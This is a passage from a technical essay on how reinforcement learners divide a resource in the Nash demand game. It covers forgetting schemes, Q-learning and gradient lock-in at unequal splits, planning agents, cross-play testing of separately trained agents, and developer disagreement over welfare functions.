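$$\frac{w_{\text{new}}}{w_{\text{old}}}\;\propto\;w_{\text{old}}^{\,0.73/0.70\,-\,1}\approx w_{\text{old}}^{\,0.043}$$

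The old demand's weight has to grow about ten million times larger before the better demand's weight doubles relative to it. If player 1 invented the better demand at turn 1,000, that would take about ten billion turns. The better demand eventually wins, but too slowly to observe in a simulation of practical length.

Invention creates some pressure against extreme splits. Player 2 earns little, so its total weight grows slowly and it keeps inventing demands almost three times as often as player 1. Many of these new demands cause collisions, and player 1 misses out on its 0.7 each time. Freeborn suggests that this can push a very high demand down over time. The pressure is strongest early on, when invention is common, and fades as invention becomes rarer.

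### Three kinds of forgetting

If traps come from old weights that never shrink, letting learners forget should help. Freeborn's 2022 paper tries three methods:

- Weighted forgetting (his method A). Each turn, with a probability of 30 percent, a player takes 1 unit of weight off one demand. Heavier demands are more likely to lose weight.
- Even forgetting (his method B). This works the same way, except that every demand has an equal chance of losing weight.
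- Discounting. Every weight except the mutator's shrinks by a fixed percentage each turn.

The results, again from 10,000 runs of 100,000 turns, were as follows. The last column comes from the mean rewards.

| Method | Mean demand | Mean reward | Mean reward gap | Resource wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forgetting | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.20 | about 15% |
| Weighted forgetting | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 6% |
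| Even forgetting | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 8% |
| Discounting, 0.5% a turn | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 10% |
| Discounting, 1% a turn | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 14% |
| Discounting, 5% a turn | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 54% |

Weighted forgetting improved both efficiency and equality, and it raised the share of average rewards between 0.4 and 0.6 from 46% to 66%. With it, only splits between 0.3 and 0.7 can last in the long run. A player that always demands 0.2 gains at most 0.2 in weight each turn and loses 0.3 on average, so the demand eventually disappears. A demand above 0.7 can't last either, because it leaves the partner with less than 0.3.

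The method sometimes backfired early in a run. In one example, player 1 quickly forgot how to demand everything and was left demanding nothing. Player 2 built up a large weight on demanding the whole resource, so almost every new demand player 1 invented caused a collision. They approached a compromise only toward the end of the first 1,000 turns, with demands of about 0.25 and 0.6.

The even forgetting method made the players less equal. A well-established low demand loses weight no more often than any other demand, so it can survive. According to the paper's summary, this method had little effect on efficiency, but the mean rewards imply that it cut waste by roughly half. Collisions must have been very rare, since mean demands and mean rewards are almost the same. Even forgetting probably removes rarely used demands, which have little weight to lose and are a likely source of collisions.

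Discounting limits how much weight a player can accumulate. The total settles near the player's average reward divided by the discount rate. At 1 percent this is about 43, so the player keeps inventing about once every 44 turns, however long the run. At 5 percent the total is under 5, and the player invents nearly a fifth of the time. More invention also causes more collisions, which lower rewards, shrink the weights and lead to still more invention. This would explain why the mean reward dropped so sharply between the two rates. Small errors had little effect by comparison. When Freeborn made discounting learners pick a demand at random up to 10 percent of the time, mean rewards fell by less than 5 percent.

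Discounting by 0.5 percent reduces waste and leaves the gap almost unchanged compared with Freeborn's main results without forgetting, which have a mean reward of 0.42 and a gap of 0.20. His claim that discounting makes players more equal but increases waste therefore seems wrong for low discount rates. His comparison uses a zero-discounting column with a mean reward of 0.46 and a gap of 0.26, which are the figures for even forgetting.

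### When more exploration helps

Freeborn's 2023 paper systematically varies the amount of forgetting. It simulates the basic model and five variations, with 10,000 runs of 10,000 turns for each setting. Two of the variations are new. One fixes the probability of invention, and the other discards all rewards older than a certain number of turns. Players start with only the mutator, except in the fixed-invention version.

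The paper's equality score seems to be 1 minus the gap in average rewards over a whole run, not the round-by-round gap in its printed formula. Players who always choose at random score 1.00, even though their rewards differ by about a sixth of the resource in an average turn. A selection of Freeborn's results shows how the two measures move:

| Variation | Setting | Efficiency | Equality score |
|---|---|---|---|
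| Basic model | | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Weighted forgetting | 30% chance per turn | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | 42% | 0.54 | 0.97 |
| Even forgetting | 10% chance per turn | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| | 46% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| | 52% | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Discounting | 0.3% per turn | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| | 2.4% | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| Fixed chance of invention | 0.4% per turn | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| | 10% | 0.41 | 0.94 |
| Limited memory | last 320 turns | 0.82 | 0.81 |
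| | last 10 turns | 0.57 | 0.98 |

A little forgetting made the players more efficient but not much more equal, and sometimes less equal. Forgetting lets a pair replace demands that fit together badly, but this doesn't necessarily make their shares more equal. For example, if player 1 moves from 0.70 to 0.74 while player 2 stays at 0.25, the waste falls from 0.05 to 0.01 but the gap grows from 0.45 to 0.49. Forgetting can also favor one player by chance. According to Freeborn, one player may lose its high demands before they have gained much weight, which leaves the other free to establish a high demand.

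With too much exploration, players made so many random demands that neither could keep an advantage. Their average rewards became almost equal, but much of the resource went to waste. With no learning, efficiency fell to about a third. Freeborn rightly says that such equality is of little use to either player, since they haven't agreed on anything. Between too little exploration and too much, he finds a small range where more exploration raises both efficiency and equality.

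But his explanation of equality at high rates of exploration doesn't fit every result. Under even forgetting at 46 percent, players reached an equality score of 0.97 while collecting 86 percent of the resource, which they couldn't have done by choosing mostly at random. The equality probably comes from the same minimum that applies under weighted forgetting. Once only one of a player's demands has any weight, all the forgetting falls on that demand, so it has to earn at least 0.46 per turn to keep its weight. Two players can both manage this only if they split the resource almost equally.

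This is the best combination of efficiency and equality in the study, but it needs careful tuning. At 52 percent, the minimum is more than half the resource, so two players can't both reach it and efficiency drops to 0.50. A designer would have to set the rate of forgetting to suit the size of the resource, which would in effect build the equal split into the learning rule.

A fixed chance of invention was less efficient than the basic model at every setting, and less equal at the settings where efficiency was highest. Freeborn concludes that it is better to explore a lot at first and less later. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these players started with only a demand of zero. At the lowest nonzero rate studied, a player took more than 1,000 turns on average to invent its first demand above zero, and whoever invented one first had a head start.

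### Which results depend on the setup

The continuous range of demands explains only some of the waste. In another test in the 2022 paper, Freeborn limited new demands to multiples of 0.05, so that two players' demands could add up to exactly the whole resource. Some pairs settled on splits such as 0.45 and 0.55. The mean reward without forgetting rose only from 0.42 to 0.44, which still leaves about 12 percent of the resource wasted, and the mean gap between players was 0.22. Inequality therefore doesn't depend on continuous demands, though its size depends on which demands are available. In the ten-unit game, for example, two players who always avoid collisions can't be more than 0.20 apart.

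Starting demands made little difference in the version without forgetting. When players began with only the mutator instead of the two all-or-nothing demands, the mean reward was 0.43 and the mean gap 0.21. But the all-or-nothing demands had a weight of only 1 each, so later rewards soon outweighed them, and this test doesn't show what would happen if players began with strong habits. Roth and Erev's ultimatum simulations suggest that such habits would matter, since learners with different starting weights were still making different demands after 100,000 rounds.

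The longer runs had less waste but were no more equal. Players who started with only the mutator had an average efficiency of 0.78 over 10,000 turns and 0.86 over 100,000, while the reward gap was 0.19 in the shorter runs and 0.21 in the longer ones. If the two models are otherwise the same, efficiency must have averaged about 0.87 over the last 90,000 turns of the longer runs. However, the models may differ in how they weight a new demand. In the 2023 paper, it starts with a weight of 1, while a worked example in the 2022 paper gives it only the reward it has just earned. Under that version, a new demand that causes a collision the first time would have no weight, and the player would never try it again.

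## Training Q-learning and deep learning agents independently

Q-learning and policy-gradient methods, the basis of most deep reinforcement learning, can learn from demands that fail because they add up to more than the resource, which Roth–Erev learners cannot do. Two independent learners of either kind can reach an equal split without any notion of fairness, but small differences in how they start or explore can leave one of them stuck with a share of 4.

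### The two update rules

A Q-learner keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of what each demand $a$ is worth. If it has no memory of past rounds, it moves the estimate for its latest demand part of the way toward the payoff $r$:

$$Q(a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(a)+\alpha\, r$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually makes the demand with the highest estimate, but with probability $\varepsilon$ it explores by choosing at random.

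Suppose the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.1 and two agents start by estimating that demands of 4, 5 and 6 will earn 4, 5 and 6, as if every demand succeeded. Both demand 6 and get nothing, which lowers their estimates for 6 to 5.4. They both demand 6 again, and the estimates fall to 4.86. In the third round both demand 5, and from then on they split the resource equally.

If the estimates start at zero, chance matters more. The agents choose at random until their demands are compatible, and then each repeats the demand that earned a reward. Three of the six compatible pairs are equilibria (5–5, 6–4 and 4–6), so the agents may settle on one immediately. If they start on 4–4, they must find better demands by exploring. An agent needs 11 successful tries of 6 before it prefers 6 to 4, but 16 successful tries of 5 before it prefers 5 to 4, so one agent will usually move to 6 and leave the other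 with 4.

A policy-gradient learner adjusts its probabilities directly. Take an agent that can demand only 4 or 6, and let $\theta$ determine its probability of demanding 6, $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. After each round it updates

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(r-b)\,\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial\theta}$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of the demand it made, $\eta$ is the step size and $b$ is a baseline payoff for comparison. With a baseline of 4, a step size of 0.1 and even odds, a successful demand for 6 raises $p$ from 50 to 52.5 percent, and a collision lowers it to 45 percent. Demanding 4 earns exactly the baseline and changes nothing. Since a collision moves the agent twice as far as a success, it drifts toward 6 only if its partner demands 6 less than a third of the time.

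### Lock-in when players can demand only 4 or 6

Let player 1 demand 6 with probability $p$ and player 2 demand 6 with probability $q$. Player 1's average payoff is

$$V_1=6p(1-q)+4(1-p)$$

Under gradient ascent, each player changes its probability in the direction that raises its own average payoff, at a speed proportional to the slope:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2-6q\qquad\qquad\frac{dq}{dt}=2-6p$$

Both rates are zero at $(1/3,1/3)$, which is the wasteful convention. Subtracting and adding the two equations gives

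$$\frac{d}{dt}(p-q)=6(p-q)\qquad\qquad\frac{d}{dt}\left(p+q-\tfrac23\right)=-6\left(p+q-\tfrac23\right)$$

The gap between the players' probabilities of demanding 6 grows exponentially, while the average of the two moves toward one third. The point $(1/3,1/3)$ is therefore a saddle, which the players approach if their probabilities are equal but move away from if they differ. The player who starts with the higher probability ends up always demanding 6, and the other always demanding 4.

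For example, if the players start at 90 and 80 percent, both back off at first because they collide so often. But player 2 faces the greedier partner, so it backs off faster. When it has dropped to 33 percent, player 1 is still at about 67 percent. Player 1 then starts to climb again while player 2 keeps falling. A starting gap of 1 percentage point would produce the same division, but more slowly. If the players start out exactly equal, chance in the first sampled rounds will usually separate them.

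The equations above change $p$ and $q$ directly. If the players update $\theta$ instead, they move at different speeds, but neither has an advantage, so the player with the higher starting probability still gets 6.

Different learning speeds create an advantage. If both players start with even odds of demanding 6 and player 1 learns half as fast, player 2 concedes first and player 1 gets 6. If both start by demanding 6 less than a third of the time, one of them can gain by asking for more, and the faster learner does so first. A designer who expects a greedy partner would therefore gain from making its own agent slow to learn from collisions. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (Carissimo, Nagler and Nax, 2025) examines a similar choice in a game about routing traffic. When each designer sets its agent's learning parameters for its own benefit, the agents have different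 parameters in equilibrium and cooperate little or no more than in the ordinary equilibrium.

### When learners cycle

Gradient learners do not always settle on fixed strategies. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2000), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved that when two players with two actions each use gradient ascent, either their probabilities of choosing each action converge to a Nash equilibrium, or the probabilities keep circling while the average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. In the circling case, the probabilities trace an ellipse, and the gains and losses around it cancel out, so the players earn on average what they would earn by staying at its centre.

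Learners can circle only if they react to each other in opposite ways, as when one gains by matching the other's choice and the other gains by avoiding a match. In a demand game where players choose between a high and a low demand, both react in the same way, by demanding less when the other demands more. Small-step gradient learners therefore can't circle forever in the game with demands of 4 and 6, even if they value the units differently.

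The theorem assumes tiny or shrinking steps, and players who know the payoffs and each other's exact probabilities. Its conclusion can fail when steps are large. Suppose both players always demand 4 and use a fixed step of 0.5. The slope is 2 for each player, so both jump to always demanding 6. The slope is then −4, so both jump back to always demanding 4. They average 2 units each, which is less than either player gets in any equilibrium of this game.

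Convergence guarantees for independent Q-learners are weaker. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025), researchers have proved convergence to a Nash equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games and in a class of two-player partnership games, where both players want the same outcome. The demand game belongs to neither class. Some modified versions of Q-learning converge in a wider class that includes the ten-unit game, but they add features such as exploration phases in which every agent holds its policy fixed. Even when these versions converge, convergence doesn't determine which agent gets 6 units.

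In Carissimo and colleagues' traffic game, ordinary Q-learners failed to settle under some parameters. They repeatedly jumped from the equilibrium toward a better joint outcome, then gradually slid back. This cycle is less likely in the ten-unit game because all its fixed-demand equilibria already use the whole resource, so agents can't raise the total by leaving them.

### What changes when players can also demand 5

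Against a partner who chooses at random from 4, 5 and 6, demanding 4 earns an average of 4, demanding 5 earns 3.33 and demanding 6 earns 2. Early learning therefore favours low demands. But agents also abandon 6 fastest because it earns the least, which makes 5 safer.

Gradient ascent raises the probability of a demand if its payoff is above the average of the three payoffs and lowers it if the payoff is below. If both players start with all three demands equally likely, the probability of 6 falls from 33 to 20 percent while the probability of 4 rises to about 42 percent. After that, 5 earns more than 4. The partner never demands 4 often enough for 6 to earn more than 5, so the pair converges to 5–5.

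A strong enough initial bias can still prevent an equal split. If player 1 starts with a 50 percent chance of demanding 6 and spreads the remaining probability evenly over its other demands, while player 2 starts out equally likely to make any demand, they reach 5–5. If player 1 instead starts with a 70 percent chance of demanding 6, player 2 lowers its demand to 4 while player 1 is still demanding 6, and they settle on 6–4.

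For Q-learners, the exploration schedule matters in a similar way. Many studies start with almost fully random play and slowly reduce exploration. While exploration is high, 4 is the best demand. Suppose both agents prefer 4 and explore with probability $\varepsilon$. Demanding 5 then earns $5-\tfrac53\varepsilon$ and demanding 6 earns $6-4\varepsilon$. As exploration declines, 5 becomes better than 4 at $\varepsilon=0.6$, before 6 does at 0.5. If the agents' value estimates keep up with the decline, both switch to 5 at about the same time, and demanding 6 then earns less than demanding 5. An agent that explores only 1 percent of the time from the beginning doesn't go through this stage, so what it learns depends much more on which demands happen to succeed first.

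The preference for low demands also depends on the grid. When players can demand any whole number from 1 to 9, a demand of $d$ against a random partner earns $d(10-d)/9$ on average. A demand of 5 earns the most, 2.78 units, compared with 2.67 for 4 or 6. Early learning on the wider grid therefore favors the equal split, even though the grid also contains equilibria as lopsided as 9–1.

### What memory of the last round adds

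With memory of the last round, a Q-learner keeps a separate estimate for each demand in each situation. The ten-unit game has nine possible pairs of previous demands, so the agent needs 27 estimates. It also counts the future:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the previous pair of demands, $s'$ is the new pair, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the agent values later rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, earning 5 in every round is worth $5/(1-0.9)=50$.

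This term can make it worthwhile to hold out. Suppose player 1 always gets 6 and player 2 always gets 4, which is worth 40 to player 2. If player 2 instead demands 5 until player 1 concedes, that is worth 45 with one collision, 40.5 with two and 36.5 with three, so player 2 gains if player 1 concedes within two collisions. For player 1, conceding immediately is worth 50. Demanding 6 until player 2 backs down is worth 54 with one collision and 48.6 with two, so player 1 gains from holding out only if player 2 backs down after one.

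The poorer player can hold out longer because going from 4 to 5 is a 25 percent gain, while going from 5 to 6 is only a 20 percent gain. Comparing 5/4 with 6/5 is the same as comparing $5\times5$ with $6\times4$, which is how Nash's solution picks the equal split. Q-learners don't plan this way, and must try holding out many times before their estimates reflect what follows from it.

*Decoding fairness* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the ultimatum game with two Q-learners that alternated as proposer and responder. The proposer offered a low, equal or high share, while the responder simultaneously chose one of the same three shares as the lowest it would accept. Each agent remembered the previous offer and threshold, kept separate estimates for its two roles, and explored 1 percent of the time. In the main comparison, the low share was 30 percent and the high share was 80 percent.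 The study averaged its results over 100 runs, measuring each for 1,000 rounds after 100 million steps of learning.

Equal offers became nearly universal when agents learned slowly and cared a lot about future rewards. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the frequency of equal offers depended strongly on the size of the low offer:

| Low offer available | Outcome | Collisions a responder could afford in order to get half |
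|---|---|---|
| 10% | Almost always equal | 15 |
| 25% | About 80% equal, 20% low | 6 |
| 45% | Roughly half equal, half low | Breaks even at 1 |

The last column shows the results of the holding-out calculation above, which fit the pattern. Mild inequality was harder to remove than severe inequality because responders had less to gain by resisting it. A 6–4 split, where holding out is worth two collisions, would be among the harder cases.

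Zheng and colleagues found that in about the first 60,000 rounds, the agents stopped making choices that led to failed deals. After that, some responders who were getting the low offer raised their threshold. If the proposer then raised its offer, the pair moved to equal offers; otherwise, the responder went back to accepting the low offer. Once agents formed these preferences, exploration rarely changed them, so the 80 percent average probably reflects about four in five pairs settling on equal offers rather than individual pairs switching back and forth.

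Agents with a discount factor of 0.1 settled on low offers, since a responder that gives little weight to future rewards has no reason to reject a deal now. Agents with a learning rate of 0.9 overwrote old experience too quickly for either outcome to become stable.

This may not carry over to the demand game, for two reasons. First, when roles alternate, two agents who always make and accept low offers earn the same on average, much like players who take turns getting 6, so equal offers are fairer within each round but not over time. However, the study reports very similar results with fixed roles, where low offers do leave one player poorer. Second, a responder with a low threshold still gets half if the proposer offers half, so it has no immediate reason to raise its threshold, and the proposer can then learn that a low offer also works. In the demand game, a player who asks for 4 while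 its partner asks for 5 gets one unit less than it could each round, so agents should be less likely to move away from equality in this way.

What an agent remembers also affects how well it coordinates. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game in which people choose whether to go to a bar that is only worth visiting when most others stay home. Q-learners that saw how many people went last time could coordinate optimally with a moderate amount of exploration, but with too much they did worse than if they had all tossed coins. In earlier work, learners that considered only their own past actions kept producing large swings in attendance. In the demand game, an agent that remembers only its own last demand could likewise struggle to tell whether its partner is holding out for a larger share.

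The 2024 study concludes that maximising long-run reward is enough to explain fairness, without reputation, empathy or other outside factors. This holds for the simulated agents, which chose among only three options, one of them exactly half, and had many millions of rounds to learn. It is a weaker explanation of human fairness. The 2026 review concedes that other models of learning may reproduce the same patterns and that researchers have done little to test this one directly in behavioural experiments.

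### A proof that identical bargainers can end up unequal

Holding out can also favour the agent with the stronger starting position. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (Kamp and Fish, 2024) studies a learning rule called Follow the Regularized Leader. At each step, the agent picks the strategy that would have earned the most against its partner's past choices, minus a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy. After each game, the agent needs to see what every possible strategy would have earned, which is more information than an independent learner has.

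Kamp and Fish prove that in the simplest version, a one-round ultimatum game, the pair converges to an equilibrium in which the responder's share is the smallest of three numbers: the proposer's first offer, the responder's first threshold and the responder's reference threshold. If the proposer starts by offering 4 units out of 10 and both of the responder's thresholds are 5, the responder ends up with 4. The responder learns that accepting the lowest offer it has seen is better than getting nothing, and the proposer learns not to offer more than it has to.

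Adding a second round, in which the responder can make a counteroffer, doesn't guarantee more equal results. In one example, a firm bargains separately with two equally qualified candidates who differ only in their starting strategies. Shares come in sixteenths, delay reduces the value of a deal by 10 percent, and the firm starts by offering each candidate half. The candidate who starts out willing to accept a sixteenth ends up with a sixteenth. The other, who starts by insisting on fifteen sixteenths and planning to offer the firm almost nothing in the second round, ends up with fifteen sixteenths.

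Kamp and Fish also simulated a range of starting strategies, and every pair reached an equilibrium within 300 steps, usually an unequal one. But the results depend on how the rule breaks ties between equally good strategies. Kamp and Fish also prove that this kind of rule does about as well over time as the best fixed strategy in hindsight, which gives agents a good reason to use it. That proof covers a version with a different penalty and learning rate from the one they prove can converge to unequal splits. So it remains open whether agents that learn well in this sense would settle on the same unequal splits.

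### An agent that plans ahead in the demand game

*Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game* tests learning and foresight more directly, using the strict demand game with whole-number demands from 1 to 9. Its agents are planners, not independent learners. A planner counts how its partner has responded to each pair of previous demands, turns the counts into probabilities, and computes the best plan for the next ten rounds. Five tests compare planners with and without learning. In the first two, the partner follows a simple rule. After a collision, it keeps a low demand about the same or reduces a high one, and when units are left over, it demands more.

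| Players | Rounds without a collision | Average total, out of 600 units |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with a fixed model, and a rule-based partner | 52% | 272 |
| Planner that learns, and a rule-based partner | 66% | 365 |
| Two planners that don't learn | 77% | 438 |
| Two planners that learn from scratch | 92% | 535 |
| Two planners that first practised for 30 rounds | 97% | 565 |

Planning with a poor model of the partner helped very little. The first pair, a planner and a rule-based player, collected 45 percent of the resource, compared with 41 percent for random play. The planner earned slightly less than its partner. When both players were planners, learning raised efficiency to 89 percent, and practice raised it to 94 percent.

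These figures are averages over different values of $\omega$, the weight an agent places on avoiding waste, meaning unclaimed or excess units. For some weights, even the experienced planners collided in almost half of all rounds. When two planners both gave enough weight to waste, they avoided every collision without any learning. Learning helped most when the weights were low, which suggests that a good model of the partner can partly replace a high weight on waste.

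The divisions were also fairly even. In the two tests where both planners learned, no player averaged more than about 5.5 units per round, although the grid allowed up to 9. But both players used the same planning method and started from the same preset demand of 3, so they had little opportunity to develop different roles.

### Deep learners in other division games

There seems to be very little evidence on deep learners in the strict demand game. The available results come from games in which players exchange offers or form alliances. In principle, using a neural network doesn't remove the saddle between 4 and 6. If the network ignores the history of play, it still has to raise or lower the probability of each demand in response to its partner's demands. If it uses the history, it can learn to hold out, concede or take turns, but so can its partner.

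In these games, a deep learner's share depends heavily on how easily its partner concedes, even when the learner pursues the same reward. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained neural agents to negotiate over several issues at once. The agents learned to exploit partners that conceded on a schedule or mirrored the agents' concessions. With a more sophisticated partner that estimated their preferences, they learned to reach a fair deal, near the Nash bargaining solution, within four moves.

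*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players negotiate over items that they value differently. The researchers trained more than 100 agents by repeatedly adding new ones that learned to respond to earlier ones. They then picked the most competitive, the most cooperative and the fairest to play against people, along with a separate deep Q-learner trained in self-play. One of the two most competitive agents had used a measure that penalises inequality when it searched for good moves, so including fairness in an agent's calculations evidently doesn't guarantee generous play.

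Fairness is also harder to define when the players contribute different amounts. In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained agents representing three delivery companies to choose partners and divide the savings from sharing routes. The agreed divisions correlated well with the Shapley value, which pays each player its average contribution across all the orders in which the group could form. In the paper's worked example, all three companies together save 0.88, while the three possible pairs save 0.76, 0.24 and 0.01. The Shapley value gives the companies about 52, 39 and 9 percent of the total, so a division can be fair by this standard and still be very unequal. The agents were trained centrally, which gave them help that independent learners lack, although each acted on its own afterwards.

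*The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) simulates two firms, which may have different costs, each run by an independent Q-learner with one round of memory. It compares their profit split with eight benchmarks, including an equal split, equal relative gains and taking turns as a monopolist. The comparison needs players who differ, because in a demand game between identical players all three of these benchmarks give each player half over time. A 5–5 split in that game can't show which of them, if any, the learners would follow when their positions are unequal.

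## Pairing agents that were trained separately

Two agents that learned together can divide a resource perfectly and still do badly with anyone else. Suppose half of all training runs in the ten-unit game end with player 1 demanding 6 and player 2 demanding 4, and the other half end the other way round. Every run pays out all 10 units. If player 1 from one run then meets player 2 from another, each is equally likely to demand 6 or 4:

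| Player 1 demands | Player 2 demands | Chance | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 25% | 10 |
| 4 | 6 | 25% | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 25% | 0 |

Pairing agents that were trained separately lowers their average total payoff from 10 to 7. Agents that learned to demand 4 still earn 4, but the average for those that learned to demand 6 falls from 6 to 3.

More generally, if a fraction $f$ of runs end at (6,4) and the rest at (4,6), pairing a player 1 and a player 2 from separate runs gives an average total payoff of $10-12f(1-f)$. Nothing is lost if every run ends the same way, as when player 1 always learns more slowly and so gets 6. But if two copies of that player 1 are paired, both demand 6 and get nothing. Experimenters therefore have to test agents in the roles they will have in use.

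A few unequal runs can substantially lower cross-play payoffs even when most runs are fair. If 80 percent of runs end at 5–5 and 10 percent each at 4–6 and 6–4, agents paired across runs share 8.12 of the 10 units on average. Most of the loss comes from agents that demand 5 meeting agents that demand 6. Two turn-takers that start on the same demand do even worse, because they alternate between 4–4 and 6–6 and share an average of 4 units per round.

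### Running a cross-play test

The standard test trains the same kind of agent many times, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in a run). The experimenter freezes the agents and lets player 1 from every run play player 2 from every run. With two runs of each convention, the total payoffs are:

| | Player 2 from run A | Player 2 from run B | Player 2 from run C | Player 2 from run D |
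|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 from run A (6–4) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run B (6–4) | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 from run C (4–6) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Player 1 from run D (4–6) | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

If $M_{ij}$ is the total when player 1 from run $i$ meets player 2 from run $j$, and there are $S$ runs, the two scores are

$$\text{self-play}=\frac1S\sum_i M_{ii}\qquad\quad\text{cross-play}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}M_{ij}$$

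The self-play score is the average of the diagonal entries, here 10. The cross-play score is the average of the other entries, here 6. It is below 7 because each run is paired with only three others, two of which have the opposite convention. The difference between the two scores measures how much the agents depend on their training partners.

The individual cells matter as much as the averages, since no pair in this table earns 6. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, also found that cross-play scores tend to cluster around several values, and they trained eight runs of each version of their agents to catch the clusters. If two conventions are equally common, eight runs would almost certainly reveal both, but three runs would all end the same way a quarter of the time. If a convention appears in only one run in ten, eight runs will miss it 43 percent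 of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

The cross-play score is also less precise than the number of pairings suggests. Eight runs produce 56 off-diagonal cells, but these aren't 56 independent observations, because one unusual run affects 14 of them. Wolski and colleagues estimate their error from pairings in which each run appears only once. Li and Wellman (2024), in *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, keep all the pairings but repeatedly resample the runs with replacement and recompute the result.

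Different companies would also write different code, and changing only the random seed doesn't reproduce that difference. Wolski and colleagues varied details such as the network design and the learning-rate schedule in 22 versions of one training method. They discarded 11 versions that did badly even in self-play, so that they wouldn't mistake weak agents for incompatible ones. Among the rest, pairs of agents from different versions scored 4.85, which is not meaningfully different from the 4.89 scored by pairs from different runs of the same version.

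That result is reassuring for the game tested, where both players want the same outcome, and for Other-Play, a training method designed to stop agents from relying on arbitrary conventions. I don't expect it to hold for ordinary learners in the demand game, where the exploration schedule can determine whether a pair reaches 5–5.

If a developer's training schedule always produced agents that demand 5, agents from its separate runs would coordinate perfectly in cross-play. Testing only those pairs would not reveal collisions with agents from a schedule that sometimes produces demands of 6.

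### When developers disagree about what is fair

Stastny and colleagues ran an early test of separately trained bargainers in 2021. They had in mind companies that independently train negotiating systems and deploy them without agreeing on how the systems should behave. The agents were small by current standards, but their explanation of why such agents fail doesn't depend on the agents' size.

It separates bargaining problems into symmetric and asymmetric ones. In a symmetric problem, whenever the players can reach payoffs of $(a,b)$ they can also reach $(b,a)$. Two players who prefer different outcomes can then toss a coin that both of them see, and any impartial rule would approve. In an asymmetric problem there may be no such obvious answer. The paper's example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers:

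| | Player 2 picks Bach | Player 2 picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, and neither is better for both players. Which one is fairer depends on the welfare function:

| Welfare function | Both Bach | Both Stravinsky | Shared coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (total payoff) | **5** | 4 | 4.5 |
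| Egalitarian (payoff of the worse-off player) | 1 | **2** | 1.5 |
| Nash (product of the payoffs) | 4 | 4 | **4.5** |

The coin toss gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average, which add up to the 4.5 in the last row. Stastny and colleagues call it normative disagreement when developers train their agents on conflicting welfare functions. Not every selfish demand reflects such a disagreement. If the choice were between (15,10) and (1,11), no impartial rule would support a player holding out for the second outcome, because it has a lower total, is more unequal and leaves the worst-off player with less.

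The experiments used two learning methods. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) accounts for how an agent's behaviour changes its partner's next update, and has no explicit welfare function. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat trains a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and a second policy that minimises the partner's reward, and it switches to the second when the partner appears to defect. The researchers trained some of these agents on total payoff and others on total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

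They tested both methods on four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, players on a grid do best jointly by leaving each other's coins alone. The repeated concert game and a modified Coin Game are asymmetric bargaining problems. In the modified version, some coins require both players to arrive together and benefit one of them more. Always collecting those coins gives the highest total payoff, while an inequality-averse rule lets the poorer player sometimes collect a coin of its own.

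Because payoffs differ between games, and because the choice of welfare function was the point in dispute, the researchers scored each pair by whichever welfare function in their set was kindest to it:

$$\text{score}=\max_{w}\;\frac{w_{\text{pair}}-w_{\text{fail}}}{w_{\text{best}}-w_{\text{fail}}}$$

Here $w_{\text{pair}}$ is the pair's welfare under function $w$, $w_{\text{fail}}$ is the welfare when cooperation fails, and $w_{\text{best}}$ is the highest possible welfare. In the concert game, a pair scores 1 if it always chooses Bach together or always chooses Stravinsky together, and 0 if it never matches. A low score therefore means that the pair did poorly under every welfare function in the set, but a high score doesn't show which player benefited.

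In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents typically cooperated. In the bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when agents from different runs had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents were given no welfare function but had the same trouble in the concert game, where some runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from the two groups failed to match.

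The selection of runs may have made some of these scores higher than they would be in use. In the concert game, the researchers discarded tit-for-tat runs that were trained on total payoff but learned the egalitarian outcome. In the modified Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs were close to egalitarian, so the runs labelled utilitarian differed little from the others, and comparing them provides little evidence about conflicting norms.

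### Agents that accept more than one norm

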